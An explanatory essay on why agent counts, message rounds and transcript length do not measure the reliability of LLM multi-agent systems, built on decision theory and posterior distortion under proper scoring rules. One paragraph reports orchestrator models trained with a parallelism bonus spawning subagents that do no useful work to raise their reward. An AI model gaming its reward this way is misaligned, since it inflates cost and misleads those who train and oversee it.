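# Why transcript length, round counts and numbers of agent roles do not measure the reliability of LLM multi-agent systems

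## What do transcript length, round counts and role counts measure?

In a multi-agent system built on large language models (LLMs), several agents work on one task and exchange messages. Companies offer such systems for web research and use them to write code, review documents and plan operations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a common arrangement in which a lead agent plans the work, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and writes the final answer from their findings.

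Descriptions of LLM multi-agent systems often report how many agents take part, how many rounds of messages they exchange and how much text they write. Readers may take large numbers as a sign of care, just as they might trust a decision more after hearing that three departments had looked at it. Whether that inference is justified depends on what the numbers measure.

### A contract and three agents

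Suppose a company that never accepts unlimited liability has to decide whether to sign a sixty-page supply contract. It sets up three agents, each a language model run with its own instructions and its own context (the text the model can see while it writes). Agents can send messages and sometimes use tools such as a search engine. The planner lists the points to check. The researcher reads the contract and writes a report on those points. The reviewer reads the report but not the contract, and answers "sign" or "do not sign".

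A role, such as planner, researcher or reviewer, is a job that a designer assigns to an agent. It consists mostly of instructions, and the same model can fill all three roles. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of three agents checking a code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. A system can also add stages without adding agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a model that criticises its own work inside a single loop as one agent.

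A round is one pass in which the agents read what they have received and respond. If the reviewer sends a question back and the researcher answers it, the system has run a second round. The transcript is the complete record of an attempt at the task, including messages, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

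The terminal state is all the information available to the final decision-maker when it decides. In the contract case, this is the researcher's report and the reviewer's own instructions. The planner's notes and the researcher's intermediate work lengthen the transcript but never reach the reviewer, so the terminal state can be very short even when the transcript is long.

Reliability means the quality of the final decision, measured as expected loss. Suppose the company loses 100 units by signing an unfit contract, 10 by turning down a sound one, and nothing by deciding correctly. The expected loss is the average loss over the contracts the system will handle, and a system with a lower expected loss is more reliable. The same system could rank differently if these losses changed, so any claim about reliability needs a stated loss for each outcome.

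### What a message can lose

A posterior is the set of probabilities for the possible answers, given some information. Before anyone reads the contract, the company may know that one in five contracts from this kind of supplier is unfit. Reading the contract changes that probability. Suppose clause 14 caps the company's liability and a schedule at the back lifts the cap for data breaches. Someone who reads all sixty pages will be practically certain that the contract breaks the company's rule.

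Now suppose the researcher writes four careful pages about clause 14 but leaves out the schedule. Perhaps one in twenty contracts that would produce such a report contains a hidden exception of this kind, so the reviewer's posterior for "unfit" is 5 percent. The expected loss is then 5 units for signing and 9.5 for refusing. The reviewer signs, which is the right choice given the information it has.

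The report lost information because its four pages would have been the same whether or not the contract had the schedule, and the two contracts call for opposite decisions. A single line about the schedule would have left out nearly all of the sixty pages, but the reviewer would have been as certain as someone who had read the whole document. Both versions have three roles and one round, and the one with the longer transcript goes wrong.

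*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for a message. Its format must have room for the evidence the decision needs, the sender must select that evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly. The schedule was missing because the sender failed to select it. Counting words or rounds would not show whether any of these requirements was met.

### The claim against the counts

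*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) makes the general point in Remark 4 of its first version, from March 2026. A later revision, dated October 31, 2026, turned to the cost of going back to the source records. According to the remark, many empirical studies assess communication through "coarse proxies such as transcript length, number of roles, or number of rounds", which are easy to count and stand in for the quantity that matters. The remark states that "these proxies are not the relevant object for reliability". The relevant object is posterior distortion, meaning how far communication moves the probabilities on which the final decision rests. It has an exact formula for certain ways of scoring forecasts.

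Ao and colleagues add that a longer chain need not be worse if the extra stage preserves the posterior, and that a short one can do great damage if it compresses the evidence badly, so this is not an argument for small systems. They also require that the systems being compared start from the same outside information. If one system can look up a supplier's court record and the other cannot, they differ in more than how they communicate.

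Remark 4 refers to many studies without citing any. The point would matter little if nobody treated the counts as signs of quality, so it is worth looking for people who do.

### Counts presented as signs of quality

Product pages provide the clearest examples. SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent* documents a research feature of the Grok models that lets users choose either 4 or 16 agents. It states that "More agents means deeper, more thorough research", and the same sentence warns of higher token use (tokens are the chunks of text by which providers meter usage) and longer waits. In some interfaces, developers choose the number through the reasoning effort setting, where "low" and "medium" give 4 agents and the two higher levels give 16. The documentation gives no accuracy figure for either number, so buyers have only the agent count by which to judge the quality of the research.

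Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* leads with up to 300 subagents and over 4,000 tool calls per task. The launch post for an earlier version, *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, listed 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls under the remark that "The numbers tell part of the story". Moonshot AI also reports 33.3 percent accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, against 15.9 percent for a single agent. Unlike the number of subagents, that accuracy figure bears on reliability, although the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

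Research papers also treat such counts as signs of quality, though more mildly. Jacob (2025), in *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI*, had two simulated agents carry out tasks together and counted their turns of dialogue. Fewer turns were considered better, on the reasoning that agents who understand each other need less talk. *COOP²* (2026) summarises cooperation in eight quantities, which include plans per agent and message counts as well as the task score and the constraints the agents violated. The abstract of Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) lists 5,006 distinct roles, invented by 8 agents, among the system's emergent properties. Dochkina measured quality separately, with a judge model, and found no significant difference between 64 and 256 agents, so the paper gives little reason to treat its large counts as evidence of quality.

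SpaceXSI and Jacob interpret their counts in opposite ways, and each interpretation is plausible in its setting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) notes that a low number of messages per completed task can mean either that agents are efficient or that they fail to tell each other what they know. Because the same value can indicate good or bad performance, such a count cannot measure quality without further evidence.

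*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that performance "scales with the number of agents instantiated". Its method puts the same question to a model many times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, forty samples raised the small model Llama2-13B from 35 to 59 percent, above the 54 percent that the much larger Llama2-70B reached with one attempt. These agents were separate samples that never exchanged messages, so the result doesn't show whether longer discussions or more roles help. When Li and colleagues combined the method with debate, in which agents do read one another's answers, the two Llama2 models failed at writing code, which they attributed to noise from the other agents' answers.

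*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration (2024)* studied networks of over a thousand communicating agents and proposed a "collaborative scaling law", in which performance follows an S-shaped curve and levels off as agents are added. Later work has been less encouraging. Kim and colleagues explicitly contrast their results with the "more agents" claim, and Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that performance does not rise steadily with the number of agents.

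The best evidence that a count tracks performance comes from Anthropic, whose engineers found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. BrowseComp tests web search, where using more tokens probably often means reading more pages. The count may therefore track performance partly because the agents gathered evidence as they worked, which would put it outside the condition of Remark 4.

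### Counts reported as cost

Other work separates these counts from measures of quality. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, classifies interaction steps, input tokens, output tokens and elapsed time as measures of efficiency. *Silo-Bench* (2026) has separate measures for what agents achieve, the resources they use and how they coordinate, with communication density as the measure of coordination. *AgentWorld* (2026) reports average rounds and chats alongside success rates and comments that "More communication does not mean better collaboration". Anthropic's sample test for a coding agent lists turns, tool calls and tokens as tracked metrics, separate from the graders that decide success. OpenAI treats the number of subagents as a technical limit on how many can run at once.

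The distinction matters most when developers train a system on a count. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a coordinating model with a reward for right answers plus several smaller ones, one of which depends on whether the number of parallel calls in a round passes a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how such a bonus can lead a coordinator to start subagents that do no useful work, because starting them raises its reward. Moonshot AI reports the same danger, which it calls "fake parallelism". Its training reward covers the quality of the result, the completion of subtasks and parallelism, but the weights on subtasks and parallelism shrink to zero during training, leaving only the quality of the result.

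### What the counts measure well

Transcript length, round counts and role counts help track what a system costs to run, since SpaceXSI bills every token and every tool call, whichever agent makes it. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple query. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that, on randomly chosen tasks, parallel subagents multiplied the cost several times for a small gain in score.

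The length of the messages agents send each other can understate even the cost of running a system. *MASBench* (2026) compares the tokens in these messages with all the tokens agents generate while deciding whom to write to and what to say. Systems that send fewer tokens do not always generate fewer.

Delay is harder to measure because agents can work at the same time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) distinguishes the total number of tool-call steps from the critical path, which depends on the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 62, leaving aside the lead agent's own steps. The user waits for only 40 steps, so the speedup is 62/40, or about 1.6. A fourth subagent that merely repeated the 40-step job would raise the total to 102 and the speedup to about 2.6, but the user would still wait for 40 steps. The paper therefore interprets speedup alongside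 answer quality, critical-path cost and total tokens.

Message volume also shows how much a receiving agent has to take in. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic's early agents distracted one another with too many updates. The length of the text the receiving agent gets is the useful measure here, since the whole transcript can be many times longer without giving that agent more to read.

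The last use of transcript length is in planning human inspection. A person checking how the three agents reached their verdict on the contract has to read what they wrote, and the transcript's length is a fair guide to how long this will take. Anthropic calls human grading the gold standard but lists slowness and expense among its weaknesses. Length only helps if the inspector can open the transcript. By default, SpaceXSI returns the lead agent's tool calls and final answer and withholds the subagents' work, so going from 4 agents to 16 produces more discussion but doesn't let the user inspect more of it.

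Counts are a poor guide, however, to which cases a human should review. Ao and colleagues reject rules that call in a person after a fixed number of stages. In their analysis, a case should go to a human when the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds the expected loss from human review, regardless of how long the agents have talked. The contract's reviewer, with its 5 percent posterior, faces an expected loss of 5 units if it signs, so it should pass the file to a lawyer only if the expected loss from the lawyer's time and mistakes is less than 5 units.

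## Why does adding an agent not add information?

The argument behind Remark 4 starts from the observation that a reader who makes full use of the evidence gains nothing by deciding from a report on it instead. Ao and colleagues extend this from a single report to a whole network of agents.

### A network of agents as a decision problem

The first version of their paper describes a multi-agent system as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is an agent and each arrow carries a message. A debate with several rounds also fits this description if every turn counts as a separate point.

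Evidence enters the graph as a shared signal or as private signals. The shared signal B is the evidence the agents have in common, which is the contract in the contract example. A private signal Z is something only one agent obtains, such as the result of a database search. B and all the private signals make up H, the information available before communication. Each agent turns what it receives into a message, and the result is partly random because language models usually generate text partly by chance. The last agent receives the terminal state M and takes an action A, whose loss depends on the correct answer Y.

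V(H) is the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve by deciding from H. An ideal reader would achieve it by computing the exact probabilities H implies and taking the action with the smallest expected loss. V(M) is the same quantity for someone who sees only M.

Suppose 20 of 100 supply contracts are unfit. An ideal reader of the full texts gets every decision right, so V(B) is 0. Suppose also that the researcher reports "liability capped" for the 80 sound contracts and for 4 unfit ones, whose exceptions to the cap are in a schedule at the back, and "liability not capped" for the other 16. A reviewer with only these reports does best to sign the 84 and refuse the 16. Each unfit contract signed is a loss of 100 units, so the total loss is 400 units, compared with 800 for refusing all 100 contracts. V(M) is therefore 4 units per contract.

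### Why no network beats an ideal reader

Proposition 6 applies to any finite network of this kind and any bounded loss ℓ:

E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(H)

The left side is the network's expected loss. This loss can't fall below what an ideal reader of the same evidence would achieve, however the agents communicate.

In the proof, this reader copies the network. Because the graph has no loops, someone who holds all of H can work through it from the first agents to the last, writing each message as the agents would, making random choices with the same probabilities, and taking the action that results. This strategy has the same expected loss as the network. It is only one of the reader's possible strategies, so the best one is at least as good.

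The proof requires that the agents' random choices carry no information about Y beyond what H contains. It puts no limit on the number of agents, so a network with ten reviewers has the same bound as a network with one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the same copying argument to compare a single agent that has the full context with a team that decides from messages about it.

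A new agent can still bring new evidence, though this may depend on which model it runs on. In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat each model's training data as a private signal. They prove that voting and debate can do no better than an ideal decision-maker who has all the agents' information. On this view, a second copy of the same model adds no information, but a model trained on different data may.

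Counting a copy as new evidence can make the combined answer overconfident. The same paper proposes combining agents by multiplying their probabilities, which is exact only if their information is independent given the answer. If the two possible answers start out equally likely and two copies of one model each put 80 percent on "sound", multiplying and normalizing gives 94 percent, although the second copy added no information. The paper acknowledges that its rule becomes overconfident as the agents' information overlaps.

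### Comparing two sources of information

Proposition 6 applies a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. One source of information is a garbling of a second if someone could produce the first from the second without knowing anything more about Y. The researcher's report is a garbling of the contract, because producing it takes only the contract and the researcher's habit of overlooking schedules. By Blackwell's theorem, one source is a garbling of a second exactly when ideal decision-makers do at least as well with the second in every decision problem, whatever the losses.

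Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. For example, a screening tool might flag all 20 unfit contracts but also 20 sound ones. With the tool, the company does best to refuse the 40 flagged contracts, and it loses an average of 2 units per contract, half of what it loses with the researcher's report. If the losses are swapped, so that signing an unfit contract loses 10 units and refusing a sound one loses 100, the company still loses 2 units per contract with the tool but only 0.4 with the report. Neither source is a garbling of the other, so their ranking depends on the losses.

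The data processing inequality makes a related point about mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y a source removes on average. If M is produced from B alone, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; B)

Before anyone reads a contract, the uncertainty about its fitness is 0.72 bits. The full text removes all of it, and the researcher's report removes 0.49 bits. An agent that summarises, translates or criticises the report may lose some of that information, and its output can't remove more than 0.49 bits unless the agent draws on another source.

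Mutual information is a less complete guide to decisions than Blackwell's comparison. The screening tool removes only 0.32 bits of uncertainty, but it is the better source under the company's actual losses.

### Why role names drop out

Theorem 7 covers common evidence, where every agent works from the same B and none obtains anything new. It also limits communication to log |M|, where |M| is the number of different terminal states the last agent could receive. With logarithms to base 2, the limit is one bit for two possible states and ten bits for 1,024.

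Within a given budget, the lowest loss any network can reach equals the lowest loss a single encoder can reach. An encoder is a rule Q(m | B) that gives the probability of each message m for each possible B. Designing the network therefore amounts to choosing how to compress the evidence.

Ao and colleagues prove this in two directions. Any network turns B into M with certain probabilities, so it is an encoder and can do no better than the best encoder. Conversely, any encoder can run as a network of two agents, in which one reads B and sends M, and the other makes the best decision it can from M. If the agents are ideal, adding a third never lowers the achievable loss.

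An agent's role affects the achievable loss only through the messages it leads to. Role names such as "planner" and "critic" do not appear in Q(m | B). Suppose the company renames its researcher "senior legal analyst". If the agent keeps sending the same reports about the same contracts, V(M) stays at 4 units. The loss may fall if the new title comes with an instruction to list every schedule, because that changes the reports.

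A budget of one bit would be enough for the contract decision, because a researcher who had read everything could send "fit" or "unfit" and the reviewer would lose nothing.

This reduction to one encoder fails when agents hold different private signals. Ao and colleagues cite Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, in which the best rules can require one decision-maker to pass information to another through its actions. Proposition 6 still holds when agents have different signals, because its ideal reader sees all of them.

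### Rereading and new evidence

Many systems add a critic that checks the work before the final decision. Corollary 9 concerns what such a check can achieve. If the last agent receives an additional signal W, then

V(M, W) ≤ V(M)

and the inequality is strict for at least one loss unless W is redundant given M. A critic that only rereads M produces a comment that is a garbling of M, so the comment leaves the achievable loss where it was.

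Suppose instead that the company adds a program that searches the schedules of the 84 approved contracts and finds 3 of the 4 hidden exceptions, with no false alarms. The reviewer now signs 81 contracts, one of them unfit, and the achievable loss falls from 4 units per contract to 1. The program gave the reviewer information that was in B but missing from M. A critic with access to the contract could do the same. Neither could reduce the loss below V(B) without evidence from outside the contract. If the decision also depended on the supplier's solvency, for example, the company would need financial records.

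New evidence lowers the loss only if it can change the decision. With the company's losses, the reviewer should sign as long as the probability of "unfit" is below about 9 percent. A check that could move that probability only between 3 and 8 percent would add information about Y but save the company nothing. In a related experimental result, Ao and colleagues found that searching Wikipedia did not help on questions the model could mostly answer already, but looking up otherwise unavailable facts helped a lot.

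### Readers that are not ideal

All of these results compare networks with an ideal reader, but language models are far from ideal. They overlook things, make mistakes and run out of space for reasoning. There is good evidence that a second pass over the same material can therefore help a great deal.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model write proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, criticise them in the role of verifier, and revise them. They gave it no web search, code or other tools, and accepted a proof only after it had passed five checks. The procedure solved 5 of the 6 problems with each of three leading models. The same models had scored between 21 and 38 percent when each wrote 32 solutions and picked the most promising one. Huang and Yang attribute part of the gain to extra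 room for reasoning. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query and nearly always used them all on its first attempt.

The October revision of the paper by Ao and colleagues accommodates such results by splitting the actual risk of a decision-maker with information H into two parts:

actual risk = V(H) + e(H)

The first part is the achievable risk, and the second is the excess risk that comes from using H less well than an ideal reader would. Rereading can reduce only the excess risk, while new evidence can also reduce the achievable risk.

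In the contract example, the reviewer's information is M. Suppose the reviewer sometimes misreads the report and refuses 5 of the 80 sound contracts. Its actual loss is 4.5 units per contract, of which 4 are unavoidable for anyone who sees only the report, so a second reading could save at most 0.5 units per contract. An olympiad problem is the opposite extreme, because its statement already determines which proofs are valid. An ideal reader would lose no points, so the whole shortfall is excess risk, and rereading could reduce it substantially.

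Excess risk can be just as large when a model has to combine facts scattered through a long text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5 questions that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens, well within the model's limit. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text in one pass, 43.9 when it could write code to examine the text, and 58.0 when that code could also call a smaller model on parts of it. Those calls were in effect additional agents, and they improved the result without adding evidence. On a second task, which required using nearly every entry but not comparing every pair, GPT-5 scored 44 in one pass, 36 with code alone, and 56 with code and calls.

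Tran and Kiela produced the same effect by damaging the text. With intact text and equal reasoning budgets, their single agent usually did at least as well as a team. The single agent still beat a multi-step pipeline when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, but at 70 percent the pipeline was clearly better. An ideal reader of the damaged text would have matched the pipeline, so the pipeline's lead came from making better use of the information that was left.

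### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines how much information a source gives a reader who can apply only certain prediction rules. It scores predictions by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The usable information in a source is the amount by which seeing it lowers the best average log loss those rules can achieve. If the reader can apply every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

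With a smaller set, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Unlimited computation could decode it, so it contains everything the plain text does, but an ordinary reader can predict almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information without adding any evidence. An agent that solves an equation or sorts a disorganized file may do the same for the agent that reads its output.

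Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. A reader with unlimited computation could work out from the rules everything the program went on to learn, but any real reader has limited computation and would find a great deal in the trained program that they could not work out themselves.

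In Corollary 9, Ao and colleagues list executable tests among the checks that can lower the achievable loss. But if M contains the code, the test and everything else that determines the result, an ideal reader already knows whether the code will pass, and the result is new only to a reader who can't work it out. If the result depends on something outside M, such as the version of a library on the company's server, it is new even to an ideal reader.

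Proposition 6 sets the same lower bound for a single real agent and a real team, but the team may come closer to it, so the proposition doesn't show that the single agent will beat the team. It also ignores how much computation is needed, because it assumes an ideal reader with no computational limits.

Extra passes can reduce excess risk, but the reduction per pass varies so much that a count of rounds or tokens is a poor sign of reliability. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote, checked and revised proofs without tools and scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. The system used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. In development tests, a second version solved problems that the first could not, whereas doubling the attempts of one version added little. The second version may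 have had information that the first lacked, but a difference in reasoning fits better, because the problem statement is all the evidence an ideal reader needs for a mathematical proof.

The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both put the total at about 32 points. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where they gave the proofs more credit than the human graders did. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models shared. If so, further checks by similar models would probably have repeated the mistake. The system had found all six of the proofs it submitted by the time it had generated about 707 million of its eventual 2.31 billion tokens, so more than two-thirds of its output had no effect on the score.

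## How is posterior distortion calculated?

Proposition 6 implies that the lowest achievable loss after communication, V(M), can't be below the lowest achievable loss before it, V(H). Theorem 8, in the first version of the paper by Ao and colleagues, gives the difference between them. It applies to decision-makers who report a probability for each possible answer, so calculating the difference requires a way to score those forecasts.

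### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule s(q, y) sets the penalty for a forecast q when the correct answer is y. If the true probabilities are p, the expected penalty for reporting q is Σ p(y) s(q, y), over all possible answers y. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than p, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 60 percent, and the penalty is 1 minus the probability they gave to whatever happened. The expected penalty is 0.48 if they report 60 percent but only 0.4 if they claim to be certain of rain, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a rule of this kind, the linear score, as an example of one that is appealing but not proper. Squaring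 the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. For the same 60 percent belief, *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) calculates an expected squared penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65.

The squared penalty is called the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, or log loss.

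Every proper scoring rule has a corresponding divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p(y) [s(q, y) − s(p, y)]

This is the average extra penalty for reporting q when the true probabilities are p. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that it is also the value of information that moves a forecaster from q to p. In a multi-agent system, it can therefore measure the value of the information lost in communication.

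### The theorem and its proof

Let π_H be the posterior given the original information and π_M the posterior given the terminal state. Posterior distortion is the average of D(π_H, π_M) over the cases the system handles. Theorem 8 states that

V(M) − V(H) = E[D(π_H, π_M)]

where V now measures loss by the scoring rule.

The proof starts from the fact that the rule is proper, so someone who knows H minimizes the average penalty by reporting π_H, and someone who knows only M minimizes it by reporting π_M. V(H) and V(M) are therefore the average penalties on π_H and π_M, respectively.

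The agents produced M from H, so someone who already has H learns nothing more about the answer from M. Among all cases with a particular H and M, the correct answer is therefore y with probability π_H(y). In those cases, reporting π_M instead of π_H adds an average penalty of

Σ π_H(y) [s(π_M, y) − s(π_H, y)]

which is D(π_H, π_M) by definition. Averaging over all values of H and M gives the theorem. Under a strictly proper rule, the gap is zero only if communication leaves the posterior unchanged, apart from cases that have zero probability.

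Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived an equivalent equation for comparing a forecast with a less informed one, with weather forecasting as the main application. Ao and colleagues contribute its application to messages between agents.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss, −log q(y), grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero. Its divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). Theorem 8 then becomes

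V(M) − V(H) = E[KL(π_H‖π_M)] = I(Y; H | M)

The last term is a conditional mutual information, the average amount that someone who has read M would still learn about the answer by seeing H. In the contract example, the researcher's report removes 0.49 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so its posterior distortion is 0.23 bits. The calculations below use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

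For the Brier score, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, counting the correct answer as 1 and all others as 0. The distortion is the expected squared distance between the two posteriors:

V(M) − V(H) = E[Σ (π_H(y) − π_M(y))²]

When there are two possible answers, this is twice the squared change in either probability. Some authors count only one of the two probabilities, which halves every value.

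The two measures can give different values for the same shift. Moving a probability from 50 to 41 percent or from 10 to 1 percent gives a Brier distortion of about 0.016 in both cases. Under log loss, the first shift gives 0.016 nats and the second 0.144, because a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is 10 percent incurs a very large penalty whenever the event happens.

### Three ways to pass on the same evidence

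Suppose a company wants to know whether each of its suppliers will deliver on time. Given the full file, the probability is 90 percent for half of the suppliers and 10 percent for the other half. Someone who hasn't seen the file would say 50 percent for each.

In one system, five agents each copy the finding word for word and pass it on. The final reader still assigns a probability of 90 or 10 percent, so the posterior distortion is zero.

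In another system, a single agent writes a summary that leaves out the finding, so the reader's probability returns to 50 percent for every supplier. For a supplier at 90 percent, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats, and by symmetry it is the same for a supplier at 10 percent. The Brier distortion is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 in both cases.

Suppose a relay replaces the summary and reports whether the file was favorable, but randomly reverses the finding 10 percent of the time. A reader who knows this error rate should put the probability at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after a favorable report, and at 0.18 after an unfavorable one. The divergence is 0.025 nats when the report is correct and 1.238 nats when it is reversed. The average is 0.146 nats, about 85 percent of which comes from the reversed reports.

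| System | Agents before the reader | Reader's posterior | Log-loss distortion | Brier distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copying | 5 | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Occasional reversal | 1 | 0.82 or 0.18 | 0.146 nats | 0.115 |
| Finding left out | 1 | 0.50 | 0.368 nats | 0.32 |

The copying system is the best of the three even though it has the most stages, so treating extra stages as a sign of danger would wrongly rank it last. Treating them as a sign of care would rank it first but would not distinguish the other two, which have the same number of stages. Transcript length is no better a guide, because the summary could run to ten pages on other matters and still lose 0.368 nats, while the relay could do its job in one word.

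### Adding up losses along a chain

If each agent in a chain sees only the message from the agent before it, the total distortion is the sum of the losses at each handoff. With M₀ = H and M_L as the last message, log loss gives

V(M_L) − V(M₀) = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

This follows from applying Theorem 8 to one handoff at a time, with H replaced by the incoming message. Ao and colleagues state the result for log loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a more general decomposition, which implies that the losses add in the same way for every proper scoring rule.

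Suppose the relay's report goes through a second relay that also reverses a tenth of what it receives. The reader's probability after a favorable report falls from 0.82 to 0.756. The second relay adds 0.084 nats to the 0.146 lost at the first, for a total of 0.231 nats when calculated from unrounded values. The second relay adds less loss than the first, despite having the same error rate, because there is less information left to lose. A relay placed after the summary that left out the finding would add no loss, however many mistakes it made.

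The loss at a handoff therefore depends on both the agent and the message it receives, so multiplying the number of stages by a fixed loss per stage would give the wrong total. The sum can still show a designer at which handoff the information disappeared. The sum doesn't apply if a later agent can go back to the file, since that agent may restore what an earlier one left out.

### Distortion is only part of the total loss

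Real readers don't always report the correct posterior. If a reader of M reports a forecast q, the decomposition by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado splits its average penalty into three parts:

average penalty = V(H) + E[D(π_H, π_M)] + E[D(π_M, q)]

The middle term is posterior distortion, and the last is the reader's excess risk.

In the supplier example, V(H) is 0.325 nats, because even the full file leaves a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The loss in communication adds 0.146 nats. Suppose the reader doesn't know that the relay sometimes reverses its findings, and so reports 90 percent after every favorable message when the correct figure is 82 percent. This error adds another 0.029 nats, which brings the total to about 0.50 nats. Recalibration, which adjusts a forecaster's stated probabilities to match past outcomes, could remove the 0.029 nats but none of the 0.146.

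Well-calibrated final forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a system's messages preserved the information. Half of the suppliers deliver on time, so a reader who gives every supplier a 50 percent chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use a case with the same probabilities to show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can lack most of the available information.

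Low distortion doesn't make a system reliable either. The five copying agents have zero distortion, yet an ideal reader of their message would still be wrong about one supplier in ten. A system with better evidence and worse communication could have a lower total loss.

### When distortion changes no decision

Some distortion has no effect on the decision. Suppose that, given the evidence, half of the contracts each have a 95 percent probability of being sound and the other half 65 percent, but the report merges the two groups, so the reader assigns 80 percent to every contract. The distortion is 0.077 nats under log loss and 0.045 under the Brier score. If wrongly signing and wrongly refusing were equally bad, the company would sign any contract that was more likely than not to be sound, so it would sign all of these with or without the distortion.

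With the losses of 100 and 10 units from the contract example, the company should sign only if the probability of "sound" is above about 91 percent. With the full evidence, it would sign the contracts at 95 percent, with an expected loss of 5 units each, and refuse those at 65 percent, with an expected loss of 6.5 units each, for an average of 5.75. With the merged report, it would refuse every contract and lose 8 units on average. The same 0.077 nats of distortion now raises the expected loss by 2.25 units per contract.

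A 1989 result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains the difference. Under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question is a weighted combination of the losses from decisions at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1. Merging forecasts of 65 and 95 percent into 80 percent affects only decisions with a threshold between those two values. Both scores include these thresholds, so both get worse, but a company whose threshold is 50 percent makes the same decisions as before.

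The scoring rule therefore has to match the stakes. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes how to construct one from any decision problem. The penalty for a forecast is the actual loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. The company signs if the forecast is above 91 percent, and the penalty is 100 if the contract is unfit. If the forecast is lower, the company refuses, and the penalty is 10 if the contract is sound. This rule is proper, and its distortion under Theorem 8 equals the number of units the company loses through communication. It is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 95 and 99 percent lead to the same action. Zero distortion under this rule means that the decisions are as good as before, even if the probabilities have changed.

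The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. For example, it reverses the ranking of the researcher's report, which misses 4 of the 20 unfit contracts, and the screening tool, which catches all 20 but also flags 20 sound ones.

| Source | Log-loss distortion | Brier distortion | Distortion under the company's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's report | 0.161 nats | 0.076 | 4 units |
| Screening tool | 0.277 nats | 0.200 | 2 units |

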